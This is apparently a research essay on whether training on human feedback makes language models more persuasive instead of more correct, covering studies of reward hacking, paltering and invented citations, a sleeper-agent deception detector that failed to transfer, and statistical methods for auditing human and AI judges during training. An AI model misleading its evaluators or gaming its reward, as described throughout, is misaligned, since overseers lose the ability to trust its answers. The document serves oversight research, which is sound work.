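The point about intention is reasonable, since a flawed reward is different from an instruction to lie. But the reply doesn't justify the study's broader claim that the effect "naturally emerges from standard, innocuous practices". Readers would not expect those practices to include using a reward model that usually lacks the information it needs. The comparison with earlier experiments is also weak. Advisers in those experiments had read the whole story, and judges were given verified quotations and could often question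 an adviser or hear an opponent. The study's own human judges could look things up in the story for three minutes, so the reward model simulated a rater with less access to the story than any of them had.

People judged the trained models' outputs less accurately and accepted more of their wrong answers, and the critique casts no doubt on that finding. But the claim that ordinary training on human feedback caused the change does not hold up. The reading results show what can happen when training rewards persuasive arguments from a model that can seldom identify the correct answer.

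### Later evidence about the cause

Later studies make the broader claim more plausible but don't establish it. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) compared models before and after training on human feedback. The share of responses that evaluators gave a perfect rating rose by 48%, to more than 80%. In a marketplace scenario, the trained model also produced more empty rhetoric, vague wording, unverified claims and paltering (misleading people with true statements). These findings concern satisfaction and style, so they don't show whether evaluators could still tell right answers from wrong ones.

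*Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) rewarded persuasion directly instead of imitating ordinary training. One AI argued with another over three rounds and was rewarded mainly for raising the other's belief that a conviction was justified. Across 1,221 cases with fixed evidence, training greatly increased the use of false information and misrepresentation, especially when the listener was hard to persuade. This is good evidence that optimizing for belief alone encourages falsehood, but the listeners were AI models, and few developers would knowingly use such a reward.

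Publicly released models also often fabricate evidence. Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, compared openly available models at different stages of training and found that the rate of invented citations rose from 4.8% to 56.7% after the later stages. A simple preference model trained only on surface features of citations favoured the later models' output 86% of the time, because it contained more citations. But a model that has learned to follow instructions may invent a source simply because someone asked for one. Naboulsi concludes that proving the reward is responsible would require changing it during training, not just comparing released models.

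### A detector that did not transfer

If people can't recognize a misleading answer, a developer might hope to detect it from activity inside the model. Anthropic had done this with sleeper agents, models that researchers train to misbehave when a trigger appears, for example by writing insecure code. Its detector used pairs of simple texts in which an AI answers yes or no to a question such as "Are you doing something dangerous?" The difference between the model's internal activity on the two texts defines a direction, and the detector scores each new output by where the model's activity falls along that direction.

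Researchers usually measure such a detector by its AUROC, the probability that it gives a randomly chosen bad output a higher score than a randomly chosen good one. Random guessing scores 50%, and Anthropic's detectors scored above 99%. Wen and colleagues built a similar detector with a small neural network in place of the simple direction, and tried many settings. It worked well on the sleeper agent but was not much better than chance on their own trained model. They reported the best score from all the settings, which would normally overstate a detector's performance, so a poor choice of settings is unlikely to explain the failure.

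This result is a good reason not to rely on a detector that has succeeded only on planted deception, but it doesn't show that the trained model had no internal sign of its mistakes. Naboulsi interprets the result as a failure to transfer from one task to another, and a detector trained on the model's own right and wrong answers might have done better. The faults in the training also suggest that the model may have had no hidden knowledge to detect, because a model that has read a tenth of the story, or half of a programming problem, may be unable to tell that its answer is wrong. A sleeper agent, by contrast, behaves differently when it sees its trigger, which gives the detector something to find.

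### A clean repeat

A repeat should vary the reward while giving every model what it needs to answer. Four versions of one model would be enough.

| Version | Text available in training | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | – | None |
| Trained for hurried approval | Full story, for both the model and the reward model | Verdicts of people with three minutes per question |
| Trained for careful approval | Full story, for both | Verdicts of people with no time limit |
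| Trained with the original faults | Shortened story for the model, none for the reward model | Verdicts of people with three minutes per question |

The comparison between hurried and careful approval matters most. Both rewards train the argument as well as the answer, so they avoid the weakness of the original reading control. If false acceptance rises only after training for hurried approval, the raters' mistakes are probably responsible. If it rises equally after both, training may simply have made the model a better writer. A rise that appears only in the faulty version would support the critics. For programming, the reward for passing every test can replace the reward for careful approval. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* used such a control. One small model's accuracy rose by 5.4 points when its reward depended on the true answers but stayed flat when its reward depended on a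 judge's verdicts.

Before recruiting anyone, the experimenter should check that the starting model can answer most questions when asked directly, and that it chooses A and B about equally often when the order of the options is random. The experimenter should do several training runs for each reward, because a single run may produce a model with an odd pattern, such as always answering B. Saving each model at several points in training would show whether false acceptance rises steadily or only near the end.

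Judges who took no part in the training should then rate all four versions without knowing which is which. They should have the same three minutes as the hurried raters and be scored with a proper scoring rule. The experimenter should report "unsure" separately from rejection, and should report how often judges accept right answers and how often they accept wrong ones. Each rate should be calculated on questions where the two versions being compared gave the same answer. Wen and colleagues published only the rate for wrong answers in this form, so readers have to infer how acceptance of right answers changed.

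The original effect was large enough to detect with 100 wrong answers, but a repeat should be able to detect a smaller one. For an 80% chance of detecting a rise in false acceptance from 45% to 55%, the experimenter needs about 390 verdicts on wrong answers from each version. Adding the same number on right answers brings the total for four versions to 3,120 verdicts. At three minutes each, these would take 156 hours, compared with 150 hours for Wen and colleagues' whole study. The experimenter would need somewhat more verdicts if the repeat included several training runs or many verdicts from the same judge.

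Finding enough questions that both models get wrong may be harder than paying for the verdicts. If the starting model is right 49% of the time and a trained version 72%, both will be wrong on at most 28% of questions, and on about 14% if their mistakes are unrelated. Finding 390 questions that both get wrong would then take between 1,400 and 2,700 questions, none of which the models should have seen in training. The experimenter could use fewer questions by assigning each version wrong answers to defend, but at least part of the sample should consist of the models' own mistakes, which may be harder to detect.

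## Choosing the measure of informativeness

The repeat experiment would produce about 3,000 verdicts, most with a stated probability. The experimenter would have to decide what to calculate from them, and common measures can lead to different conclusions about whether people's judgment has improved. The n-argument model is good for comparing these measures because its true rates are known exactly.

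### One judge, ten measures

Here, the unaware judge from the model accepts an answer if convinced and otherwise rejects it. Half the answers are right. Whatever n is, this judge estimates the chance that an answer is right as 75% after a convincing argument and 44% after an unconvincing one.

| Measure | n = 1 | n = 5 | n = 10 | n = 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True acceptance rate | 30% | 83% | 97% | over 99.9% |
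| False acceptance rate | 10% | 41% | 65% | 96% |
| Accuracy | 60% | 71% | 66% | 52% |
| Matthews correlation | 0.25 | 0.44 | 0.41 | 0.15 |
| Sensitivity, d′ | 0.76 | 1.19 | 1.52 | 2.36 |
| Response bias, c | 0.90 | −0.37 | −1.15 | −2.90 |
| Mutual information (bits) | 0.047 | 0.143 | 0.139 | 0.021 |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.234 | 0.224 | 0.251 | 0.305 |
| Accuracy among the most confident verdicts | 75% | 67% | 60% | 51% |
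| Gain in logarithmic score over the prior (bits) | +0.047 | +0.073 | −0.015 | −0.183 |

The number of drafts that makes the verdicts most useful depends on the measure. It is 1 by false acceptance rate, 3 by logarithmic score, 5 by accuracy, 6 by Matthews correlation and 7 by mutual information. Sensitivity keeps rising with more drafts, even though a convincing argument is nearly worthless as evidence by 30 drafts.

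### Accuracy and the share of right answers

Let *a* be the true acceptance rate, *f* the false acceptance rate and *s* the share of answers that are right. Then

accuracy = s·a + (1 − s)(1 − f)

The same judge can therefore have very different accuracy on different sets of questions. At n = 10, the judge in the table is right 54% of the time if 30% of the answers are correct, 66% if half are, and 91% if 90% are. In the last case, accepting every answer without reading it would score 90%.

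Accuracy can rise as the verdicts become less informative. If 90% of answers are right, this judge's accuracy rises from 81% at n = 5 to 90% at n = 30, while the mutual information between verdict and truth falls from 0.057 to 0.014 bits.

An experimenter can avoid this by averaging *a* and 1 − *f*, as Khan and colleagues did, or by reporting the difference *a* − *f*. Neither measure depends on the share of right answers. The difference is also called Youden's index or informedness, and its values in the table are, in order, 0.20, 0.42, 0.32 and 0.04. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues proposed a similar comparison, the agent score difference, which uses stated probabilities instead of acceptance rates.

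### False acceptance and the Matthews correlation

The false acceptance rate measures the failure that developers fear most, but *A comprehensive survey of error measures for evaluating binary decision making* points out that it uses only two of the four counts, so a judge who rejects everything has a perfect rate of zero. In the table, the rate quadruples between n = 1 and n = 5, yet the verdicts become three times as informative because acceptance of right answers rises even more.

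The Matthews correlation uses all four counts. It is the ordinary correlation between verdict and truth when each is coded as 0 or 1. If TP and FN are the right answers accepted and rejected, and FP and TN are the wrong answers accepted and rejected, then

Matthews correlation = (TP·TN − FP·FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)]

The phi coefficient ranges from −1, when every verdict is wrong, to 1, when every verdict is right. For the hardware shop's old assistant it is (45·30 − 10·15) / √(55·60·40·45) = 0.49, and for the new one 0.20. Its square is the share of the initial uncertainty, measured by the Brier score, that the verdict removes for someone who knows the judge's record. This share is 19% at n = 5 and 2% at n = 30.

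The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) depends on the mix of right and wrong answers. With the acceptance rates from n = 5, it is 0.44 if half the answers are right but 0.31 if 90% are. *The advantages of the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) over F1 score* (Chicco and Jurman, 2020) therefore goes too far in describing it as unaffected by an uneven mix. The paper also recommends MCC over accuracy, and MCC is still much harder to game, since a judge who accepts everything can't score well on it.

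For a judge who accepts every answer, the formula gives zero divided by zero. Chicco and Jurman show that the sensible value is zero, but the estimate is already unstable when a judge rejects only a few answers. At n = 30, the judge rejects about two answers in 100. If an experiment with 50 right and 50 wrong answers contains one correct rejection and no other, the correlation is 0.10, and with three it is 0.18. An experimenter who expects judges to accept nearly everything needs many more wrong answers than usual.

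Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) used the Matthews correlation as their main measure of an AI judge in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. They trained a model on mathematics problems, using a weaker model's approval as the reward, and defined reward hacking as a fall in the judge's correlation. Without a critic, the reward rose while the correlation fell, and the trained model's accuracy peaked and then declined.

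The share of right answers changed during training, which could have caused part of the fall in the correlation. For example, with the acceptance rates held at their n = 10 values, the correlation would drop from 0.45 to 0.41 if the share of right answers fell from 73%, roughly the model's peak, to 50%. This can't explain the whole fall, because approval rose while fewer answers were right, so the judge must have become easier to please. Tracking *a* − *f* as well would show how much of the decline came from the judge, because *a* − *f* doesn't depend on the share of right answers.

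### Sensitivity and response bias

Psychologists often use signal detection theory to separate how well people can tell two things apart from how readily they say yes. In this theory, each argument gives the judge an impression of strength, and the judge accepts if the impression exceeds a cutoff. Sensitivity, d′, is the distance between the average impressions for right and wrong answers, in standard deviations. Response bias, c, is the position of the cutoff, with negative values for a judge who accepts readily. Miyoshi, Rahnev and Lau (2026), in *Correcting for unequal variance in signal detection models using response time*, give the usual formulas:

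d′ = z(a) − z(f)

c = −½[z(a) + z(f)]

Here z converts a proportion into the corresponding point on a normal curve, so z(50%) is 0 and z(97.5%) is 1.96.

These formulas assume that impressions of right and wrong answers follow two normal curves with the same spread. If so, the d′ of 2.36 at n = 30 would mean that the judge perceives the difference well but accepts too readily. The judge could be right 88% of the time by moving the cutoff halfway between the two averages. In the n-argument model, however, an argument is either convincing or unconvincing, and no stricter cutoff could separate the convincing arguments for right answers from those for wrong ones, so nobody could be right more than 52% of the time. The formula turns the small gap between 96% and over 99.9% into a large d′ because proportions near 100% are far apart on a normal curve.

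The problem remains when the curves are normal but have different spreads. Miyoshi and colleagues consider an observer for whom the impressions of one kind of item vary 1.5 times as much as those of the other. This observer's d′ is 1.33 with a strict cutoff and 0.67 with a lenient one, although their perception is the same. In data from 1,152 people doing visual detection tasks, d′ was on average 29% higher than a measure that allowed for unequal spreads.

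*Reject common measures like d′ and Corrected Recognition, embrace da* (Levi, Danino and colleagues, 2026) mentions that such an error misled research on police line-ups, which found that witnesses did better when they saw suspects one at a time. The finding relied on a ratio of identification rates that also changes when witnesses merely become more cautious. The likelihood ratio *a*/*f*, which is highest at n = 1 in the n-argument model, has the same weakness. Recruiting more people doesn't help, because in simulations the paper cites, a false difference in sensitivity became more likely to appear as the samples grew, and eventually appeared every time.

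They recommend asking for confidence ratings and calculating

d_a = √[2/(1 + r²)] · [z(a) − r·z(f)]

where r is the spread for wrong answers divided by the spread for right ones. On a six-point scale, the experimenter can draw the line between acceptance and rejection in five places. This gives five pairs of acceptance rates, from which r can be estimated. Judges who report probabilities already supply what this method needs.

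d_a assumes that the underlying distributions are normal, and the evidence Levi and colleagues give for that assumption comes from memory tests. People reading heavily selected arguments may give nearly all of them the top rating, which would leave no useful second cutoff on the rating scale. The experimenter should plot the five pairs of hit and false-alarm rates before relying on any single number.

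### Mutual information

Mutual information measures how much the verdict reduces uncertainty about whether the answer is right. Uncertainty about something with probability x is

H(x) = −x log₂ x − (1 − x) log₂(1 − x)

which is one bit at 50% and zero at 0% or 100%. If w is the approval rate, the mutual information between verdict and truth is

I = H(w) − s·H(a) − (1 − s)·H(f)

Mutual information is zero exactly when *a* = *f*, so it matches the definition of an informative verdict. It does not require any assumption about normal curves, and it properly weights rare but reliable verdicts. At n = 10, the judge rejects only 19% of answers, but 93% of those are wrong, so mutual information is still 92% of its maximum, while accuracy has fallen five points from its peak.

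Mutual information doesn't depend on whether judges accept right answers more often than wrong ones. If the two acceptance rates at n = 5 were swapped, accuracy would fall from 71% to 29%, but mutual information would still be 0.143 bits. A similar reversal occurred in the reading task of Wen and colleagues' study. Before training, judges accepted right answers 14 percentage points more often than wrong ones, and after training they accepted wrong answers 17 points more often. Assuming they accepted about half of all answers each time, mutual information rose from roughly 0.015 to 0.021 bits. An experimenter relying on mutual information alone would have concluded that training made people's verdicts more informative. Reporting the sign of *a* − *f* as well prevents this mistake.

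Mutual information is also difficult to estimate from small samples. Aznag, Bowers and colleagues (2026) note in *Sample Complexity of Peer Prediction* that no formula applied to a fixed number of verdicts gives the right value on average, and they prove the same for every measure of this family, including the one based on the Brier score. The usual estimate is too high. If judges tossed coins, the estimate from 100 verdicts would still average about 0.007 bits, a third of the true value at n = 30. The experimenter can estimate this excess by shuffling the answer key many times, recalculating each time and averaging the results.

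### What the judge's confidence is worth

The measures so far use only verdicts. A person who relies on the judge's stated probability also needs to know whether that number is any good. The gain in logarithmic score compares the judge's probabilities before and after reading the argument:

gain = average of log₂(p/p₀)

where p is the probability the judge finally gives to the truth and p₀ the probability they gave it at the start. The logarithmic rule served earlier as a way to pay judges, and here it measures what they learnt. A judge who starts at 50% and ends at 75% on the true answer gains 0.58 bits. If the answer they end up 75% sure of is false, they lose a full bit.

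This measure is closely linked to mutual information. *Theory and Applications of Proper Scoring Rules* (2014) shows that mutual information is the expected improvement in logarithmic score for someone who learns a signal and interprets it correctly. Real judges may misinterpret it. *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (2008) proved that the average score under any strictly proper rule separates into initial uncertainty, information and miscalibration, and Charpentier and Fernandes Machado (2026), in *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores*, work out the logarithmic case. For a judge whose starting probability is the true share of right answers, it gives

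gain = information in the judge's report − loss from miscalibration

In the n-argument model, each verdict comes with one fixed probability, so the information in the report equals the information in the verdict.

| n | Information (bits) | Loss from miscalibration (bits) | Gain (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.047 | 0 | +0.047 |
| 5 | 0.143 | 0.070 | +0.073 |
| 10 | 0.139 | 0.154 | −0.015 |
| 30 | 0.021 | 0.204 | −0.183 |

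At n = 10, the verdicts are nearly as informative as they ever get, but this is also the first value of n at which the judge's stated probabilities score slightly worse than saying 50% every time. A developer who looked only at the judge's score would discard useful verdicts, while one who looked only at mutual information might trust the judge's stated 75% when the true figure is 60%.

The same difference between the two measures appeared in Michael and colleagues' human consultancy sessions. The judges' stated probabilities scored worse than a constant 50%, but the rates at which they accepted right and wrong answers imply about 0.19 bits of information per verdict.

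A developer can correct miscalibration without changing the judge. At n = 10, replacing the judge's probability of 75% with 60% after an acceptance, and 44% with 7% after a rejection, turns a loss of 0.015 bits into a gain of 0.139 bits. The replacements must come from verdicts recorded at the same selection pressure, because the unaware judge's probabilities would be perfectly calibrated at n = 1 but become miscalibrated when the AI searches harder. At n = 30, even perfect correction recovers only 0.021 bits.

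Charpentier and Fernandes Machado also distinguish the information lost when a person reduces the material they see to a number. Recalibration can't restore that information, so it is better to ask judges for a probability than for a yes or no.

The Brier score is the average of (p − t)², where p is the stated probability that the answer is right and t is 1 if it is right and 0 if not. Always answering 50% scores 0.25. The Brier score separates into the same parts as the logarithmic score, and here it also becomes worse than always answering 50% at n = 10. Its penalties are milder, because a judge who is certain and wrong loses 1, while the logarithmic penalty is infinite. The experimenter can limit the logarithmic penalty by restricting the probabilities people can report, as Khan and colleagues did by allowing only 5% to 95%. Neither score alone shows whether a bad result comes from uninformative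 verdicts or misplaced confidence.

Accuracy among the most confident verdicts is a more practical measure because it shows which verdicts can be used without further checking. The experimenter picks a confidence cutoff, drops every verdict below it, and reports the accuracy of the rest and the share kept. In Khan and colleagues' finished debate transcripts, the confident verdicts were right 94% of the time. Overall accuracy was 88%, so the dropped verdicts must have been right only about three-quarters of the time, which means confidence was a useful guide to accuracy.

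In the n-argument model, a confidence cutoff becomes a bad filter as n rises. The unaware judge is confident only when it accepts, so the cutoff keeps the acceptances and drops the rejections. As n rises, the share of verdicts kept grows from 20% to 98%, while their accuracy falls from 75% to 51%. The rejections, which the judge states with only 56% confidence, become more reliable and are right 93% of the time at n = 10. Studies that use a cutoff should therefore also report accuracy for the verdicts they drop.

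### Verdicts used to train a model

When verdicts are rewards, the judge's confidence usually matters less than whether right answers earn more than wrong ones. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, analysed a training method in which a model writes several answers to the same question, and each answer's reward is compared with the group's average and divided by the group's spread. They showed that the average advantage of a right answer over a wrong one is

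(a − f) / √[w(1 − w)]

Wrong answers gradually disappear if *a* is greater than *f* and take over if *f* is greater. Noise in the verdicts otherwise changes only how fast this happens. Experiments on Python programming, with errors added artificially to the rewards, showed the same reversal at *a* = *f*.

When half the answers are right, this advantage is exactly twice the Matthews correlation, so the correlation is a natural measure of how strongly verdicts influence this kind of training. In the table, that influence is almost as strong at n = 10 as at n = 5.

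Accuracy would be a poor measure of informativeness here. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) reports training runs with many combinations of error rates. A checker that accepted 95% of right programs (*a*) and 50% of wrong ones (*f*) led to a peak test score of 0.878, and one that accepted 50% of right programs and 5% of wrong ones led to 0.896. Both have an *a* − *f* of 0.45, but if 90% of programs were right, their accuracies would be 91% and 55%. The lowest score in the set, 0.781, came from a checker that accepted half of the right programs and half of the wrong ones, so its *a* − *f* was zero. Most settings had only one run, so small differences mean little, but the pattern fits the theory that the training result depends on *a* − *f*.

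According to the theory, training could succeed even at n = 30, where *a* − *f* is still 0.04. That is too optimistic if some wrong answers are much more convincing than others. Suppose judges accept 80% of right answers, 10% of blatantly wrong ones and 95% of subtly wrong ones, and a tenth of the wrong answers are subtle. The average false acceptance rate is 18.5%, so *a* − *f* is high, at 0.615. But training rewards subtly wrong answers more than right ones, so the subtly wrong answers will spread once the blatantly wrong ones are gone.

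*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) found a mild real case of this problem with imperfect program tests. As the average rates predicted, wrong programs didn't become more common during training, but close to half of the mistaken reward went to programs with real bugs, which were concentrated in particular tasks. For training, the experimenter should therefore calculate *a* − *f* separately for the most convincing kinds of wrong answer.

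### Verdicts used to choose or decide

A developer may also use judges to pick the best of several answers to one question. Measures that pool all questions can then mislead, because a judge may give high scores on easy questions and low scores on hard ones without telling good answers from bad within either. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, tested an AI judge on 5,000 prompts with four candidate answers each. Its scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference scores overall, but only 0.27 within prompts. Landesberg measured its usefulness by recovery:

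recovery = (quality of judge's choice − quality of random choice) / (quality of best choice − quality of random choice)

Recovery was 21%, partly because the judge gave both answers the same score in two-thirds of the pairs. Asking it to compare two answers directly raised recovery to 61% on a simpler task with two candidates. But when Kenton, Janzer and colleagues trained a model by rewarding it for winning such comparisons, it learned to exploit the judge faster than when the judge saw one solution at a time.

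In open consultancy, judges could seem able to tell right answers from wrong ones just by accepting answers to questions that look easy. Consultancy with assigned sides avoids this pooling problem because each question is equally likely to appear with a right or a wrong answer.

If someone acts on each verdict separately, the right measure depends on how harmful mistakes are. Suppose a company publishes every answer the judge accepts, earning $1 for each right one and losing $1 for each wrong one. Per 100 answers, it makes $10 at n = 1, $21 at n = 5, $16 at n = 10 and $2 at n = 30. If each wrong answer costs $2 instead, it makes $5 at n = 1 and about $1 at n = 5, but loses $17 at n = 10 and $46 at n = 30. The best choice changes from n = 5 to n = 1, a single unselected argument, even though the verdict at n = 1 contains only a third as much information.

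No general measure can settle such cases. An acceptance is more trustworthy at n = 1 than at n = 5, but a rejection is less trustworthy, so which set of verdicts is more useful depends on what the user will do with them. Adding random noise to verdicts can't make them more useful for any decision, but that doesn't help rank these two sets, because neither is a noisy copy of the other.

If experimenters publish the four counts for each condition and every probability that judges stated before and after the argument, readers can calculate whichever measure they need.

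| Purpose | Measure |
|---|---|
| Test whether judges can tell right from wrong | *a* − *f*, with both rates shown |
| Compare how much verdicts reveal at different selection pressures | Mutual information, with the sign of *a* − *f* |
| Separate discernment from readiness to accept | d_a from confidence ratings, after plotting the rates |
| Use stated probabilities as they are | Gain in logarithmic score, or Brier score |
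| Decide which verdicts need checking | Accuracy above and below each confidence cutoff, with the share kept |
| Train a model on the verdicts | *a* − *f* for each kind of wrong answer, and the Matthews correlation |
| Choose among answers to the same question | Recovery |
| Act on each verdict | Average gain or loss under the real costs |

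## Detecting the decline early

A developer who compares people's judgments only before and after training will discover a decline too late to prevent it. Audits at several checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training, let the developer stop sooner and go back to an earlier copy. The developer can't detect the decline from people's approval of the model's answers, because approval can rise whether the answers become more correct or only more convincing.

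### An audit at every checkpoint

1. Before training, set aside questions with known answers and keep them out of the training data.
2. Measure how often judges accept right and wrong answers from the starting model, and write down a stopping rule.
3. At each checkpoint, have the model answer the audit questions and argue for its answers. On some questions, assign it a wrong answer to defend.
4. Recruit judges who haven't seen these questions. Show them the new arguments mixed with some from the starting model, without saying which model wrote which.
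5. Count acceptances of right and wrong answers separately, record the judges' confidence, and apply the rule.

Each test needs new arguments because a judge can keep doing well on old answers while failing on new ones. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of automatic checkers that reward models in training. One AI checker rejected 68% of wrong answers when the model writing them was weak, but only 17% when it was stronger. A developer who kept testing the checker only on the weak model's answers would have missed the change.

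The starting model's arguments reveal changes in the judges. If this month's judges accept more of the starting model's wrong answers than last month's did, the new judges are probably more trusting or less careful, and the trained model didn't cause the increase.

The answer key needs checking too, especially where judges accepted an answer that the key marks as wrong. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* reports that its author and an AI agent examined 300 such answers and found that 17 were right. Twelve of the 17 came from one combination of model and judge, so even a key with few errors overall can distort a particular comparison.

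A stopping rule based on false acceptance alone would sometimes stop useful training. In the n-argument model, going from one argument to five quadruples false acceptance but also makes the verdicts more informative. It is better to respond to a rise in false acceptance by collecting more verdicts, and to stop training if *a* − *f*, the gap between the acceptance rates for right and wrong answers, has also fallen. For example, the developer could collect more verdicts when false acceptance is 10 points above its starting value, and stop if the larger sample confirms the rise and shows a smaller gap.

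### Which signals move first

False acceptance should rise before the judges' overall accuracy falls noticeably. Suppose 90% of a model's answers are right. If false acceptance rises from 41% to 65%, overall accuracy falls by only 2.4 points, because only 10% of the answers are wrong. If the judges' acceptance of right answers also rises by 3 points, overall accuracy increases by 0.3 points.

*Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* tracked AI judges during training on school mathematics. The table compares their false acceptance with the accuracy of the model's answers to separate test questions.

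| Model and AI judge (parameters, in billions) | False acceptance, start → late in training | Model's accuracy, start → step 150 |
|---|---|---|
| Model 0.5, judge 3 | 27% → 86% | 33% → 25% |
| Model 0.5, judge 7 | 16% → 47% | 33% → 33% |
| Model 1.5, judge 7 | 22% → 54% | 61% → 61% |

In the last two rows, an alarm based on the model's accuracy would never have gone off, although false acceptance more than doubled. In the first row, false acceptance had risen 30% of the way from its starting value to 100% by about step 17, while the accuracy of the answers written during training peaked around step 40. The study counted such a rise only if it lasted for two consecutive measurements, which filters out some sampling noise. The rise usually came before the peak, but not in every run.

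Developers can also use false acceptance to look for likely weaknesses before training begins. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) first taught a model to occasionally produce various kinds of answers that contained no solution, then measured how often AI judges accepted each kind. Ranking the kinds by how often a judge accepted them placed those the model later exploited above the others 94% of the time. Ranking them by the judge's overall accuracy did so only 38% of the time, which is worse than chance. Multiplying the false acceptance rate by how often the starting model already gave that kind of answer raised the 94% figure to 97%.

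There is less evidence about confidence. Judges may become surer of a wrong answer they would have accepted anyway, so confidence could rise before false acceptance does. Wen and colleagues found that confidence rose on their reading task, but they measured it only before and after training, so their result can't show which rose first.

The experimenter should track the share of all wrong answers that judges accept with high confidence, say at least 90%, because average confidence among accepted wrong answers can stay flat during a decline. In the n-argument model, the unaware judge's average stays at 75% while the share of wrong answers accepted with that confidence grows from 10% to 96%.

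### How many verdicts an audit needs

Let p₁ be the false acceptance rate at the start, p₂ the rate at a checkpoint, and p̄ their average. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference with a two-sided test at the 5% level, each checkpoint needs about

n = [1.96√(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84√(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₂ − p₁)²

verdicts on wrong answers, and so does the starting model. The table also gives the number needed if the developer plans 20 tests and makes each one stricter to keep the overall error rate at 5%.

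| Rise in false acceptance | Wrong answers per checkpoint, one test | Judging time at three minutes each | Wrong answers per checkpoint, 20 tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 41% → 65% | 67 | 3.4 hours | 128 |
| 41% → 51% | 390 | 19 hours | 740 |
| 41% → 46% | 1,540 | 77 hours | 2,940 |

The top row shows the rise that Wen and colleagues found on their reading task. A rise that large can be detected with an afternoon of judging, but much of the damage has happened by the time it gets that large. Detecting the rise after its first five points takes 23 times as many verdicts.

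Suppose the developer wants to detect a 10-point rise at any of 20 checkpoints and collects equal numbers of verdicts on right and wrong answers. At $35 an hour, the rate Khan and colleagues paid, each checkpoint costs about $2,600, and all 20 plus the starting model cost about $54,000.

These figures assume that the experimenter oversamples wrong answers. If a model is right 90% of the time and judges see its answers at random, they must read about 15,400 answers to judge 1,540 wrong ones. Checking answers against a key takes little effort, so the experimenter can generate many answers, use the key to find the wrong ones, and show judges equal numbers of right and wrong answers. If the model makes too few mistakes, the experimenter can add assigned wrong answers.

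The mix of right and wrong answers must stay the same at every checkpoint, because judges who see more wrong answers may become more suspicious. For the same reason, an audit in which half the answers are wrong may understate how often people accept mistakes in ordinary use. To estimate overall accuracy in ordinary use, the experimenter weights the acceptance rates for right and wrong answers by how often the model actually gives each.

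As in Wen and colleagues' study, each comparison of the model's own mistakes should use only questions that both versions got wrong.

It is also better to spread verdicts over many questions, because several verdicts on the same question provide less information. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which a checker's failures on eight answers to the same question had a correlation of 0.53. With that much correlation, eight verdicts provide about as much information as 1.7 independent ones.

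The starting measurement should use extra verdicts because every later checkpoint is compared with it. With four times as many verdicts on the starting model as on each checkpoint, detecting a five-point rise takes about 960 wrong answers per checkpoint instead of 1,540. Over 20 checkpoints, the total falls from about 32,000 to 23,000.

### Testing again and again

Every extra test adds another chance of a false alarm. If nothing changes during training, 20 independent tests at the 5% level give at least one significant result 64% of the time. If all 20 checkpoints are compared with the same starting sample, the figure is about 42%. But if the rate in that sample is too low by chance, every later checkpoint looks worse, so requiring two alarms in a row does little to prevent these false alarms.

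The simplest correction divides the 5% among the planned tests, so with 20 tests, each uses a level of 0.25%. The last column of the table uses this correction, which nearly doubles the number of verdicts needed. The correction works only if the developer decides in advance how many tests to run and how many verdicts to collect for each.

A developer who wants to check for a decline after every verdict needs a different method. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) points out that a test designed for a fixed sample loses its error guarantee if the person running it can stop at any time. E-processes, which are running scores of the evidence, keep the guarantee.

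Suppose the developer wants an alarm if false acceptance exceeds 41%, and mainly fears a rise to 65%. The score starts at 1. Each accepted wrong answer multiplies it by 0.65/0.41, or 1.59, and each rejected one multiplies it by 0.35/0.59, or 0.59. If the true rate is exactly 41%, the expected multiplier is

0.41 × (0.65/0.41) + 0.59 × (0.35/0.59) = 0.65 + 0.35 = 1

so the score doesn't grow on average. At lower rates it shrinks. The chance that it ever reaches 20 is then at most 1 in 20, however often the developer looks. If the true rate is 65%, the score typically reaches 20 in fewer than 30 verdicts.

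This takes fewer verdicts than the 67 in the table partly because it treats 41% as a known limit. If the 41% is an estimate, the developer should set the limit at the upper end of its uncertainty range.

A score designed for a large rise can miss a small one. If the true rate is 46%, the score above tends to shrink, whereas one designed for 46% reaches 20 after roughly 600 verdicts. The developer can run both and raise the alarm when their average reaches 20. A long period without problems pushes the score close to zero and delays a later alarm. Restarting the score at each checkpoint avoids this delay, but with 20 checkpoints the threshold has to rise from 20 to 400.

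### Warning signs that need no answer key

Developers most need a warning on questions whose answers nobody knows. They can't calculate how accurate human judgments are on these questions, but they can sometimes prove that accuracy is low.

Suppose each question has two possible answers, A and B. One judge reads an argument for A, another reads an argument for B, and each then picks an answer. If they pick different answers, exactly one of them is right. If they pick the same answer, both are right or both are wrong. Let d be the share of questions on which they pick different answers. Accuracy is highest if all the matching pairs are right:

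accuracy ≤ d/2 + (1 − d) = 1 − d/2

If the judges pick different answers on 60% of questions, their accuracy can't exceed 70%.

The approval rate alone also gives a ceiling. Since the advisers defend both answers to every question, half of the answers they defend are right. The approval rate w is therefore (*a* + *f*)/2, and accuracy is ½ + (*a* − *f*)/2. If w is below one half, accuracy is highest when judges accept no wrong answers, so that *a* = 2w and *f* = 0. If w is above one half, accuracy is highest when they accept every right answer, so that *a* = 1 and *f* = 2w − 1. In both cases

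accuracy ≤ ½ + the smaller of w and 1 − w

The table applies both ceilings to the judge in the n-argument model.

| Arguments written (n) | Actual accuracy | Ceiling from pairs | Ceiling from approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 67% | 70% |
| 5 | 71% | 78% | 88% |
| 10 | 66% | 68% | 69% |
| 30 | 52% | 52% | 52% |

When both ceilings are computed from the same verdicts, the one from pairs is never higher than the one from approval. Two judges who both accept or both reject have picked different answers, so an approval rate far from 50% guarantees many pairs who disagree. Both ceilings become exact as the judge approaches accepting everything, so they work best when the decline is severe.

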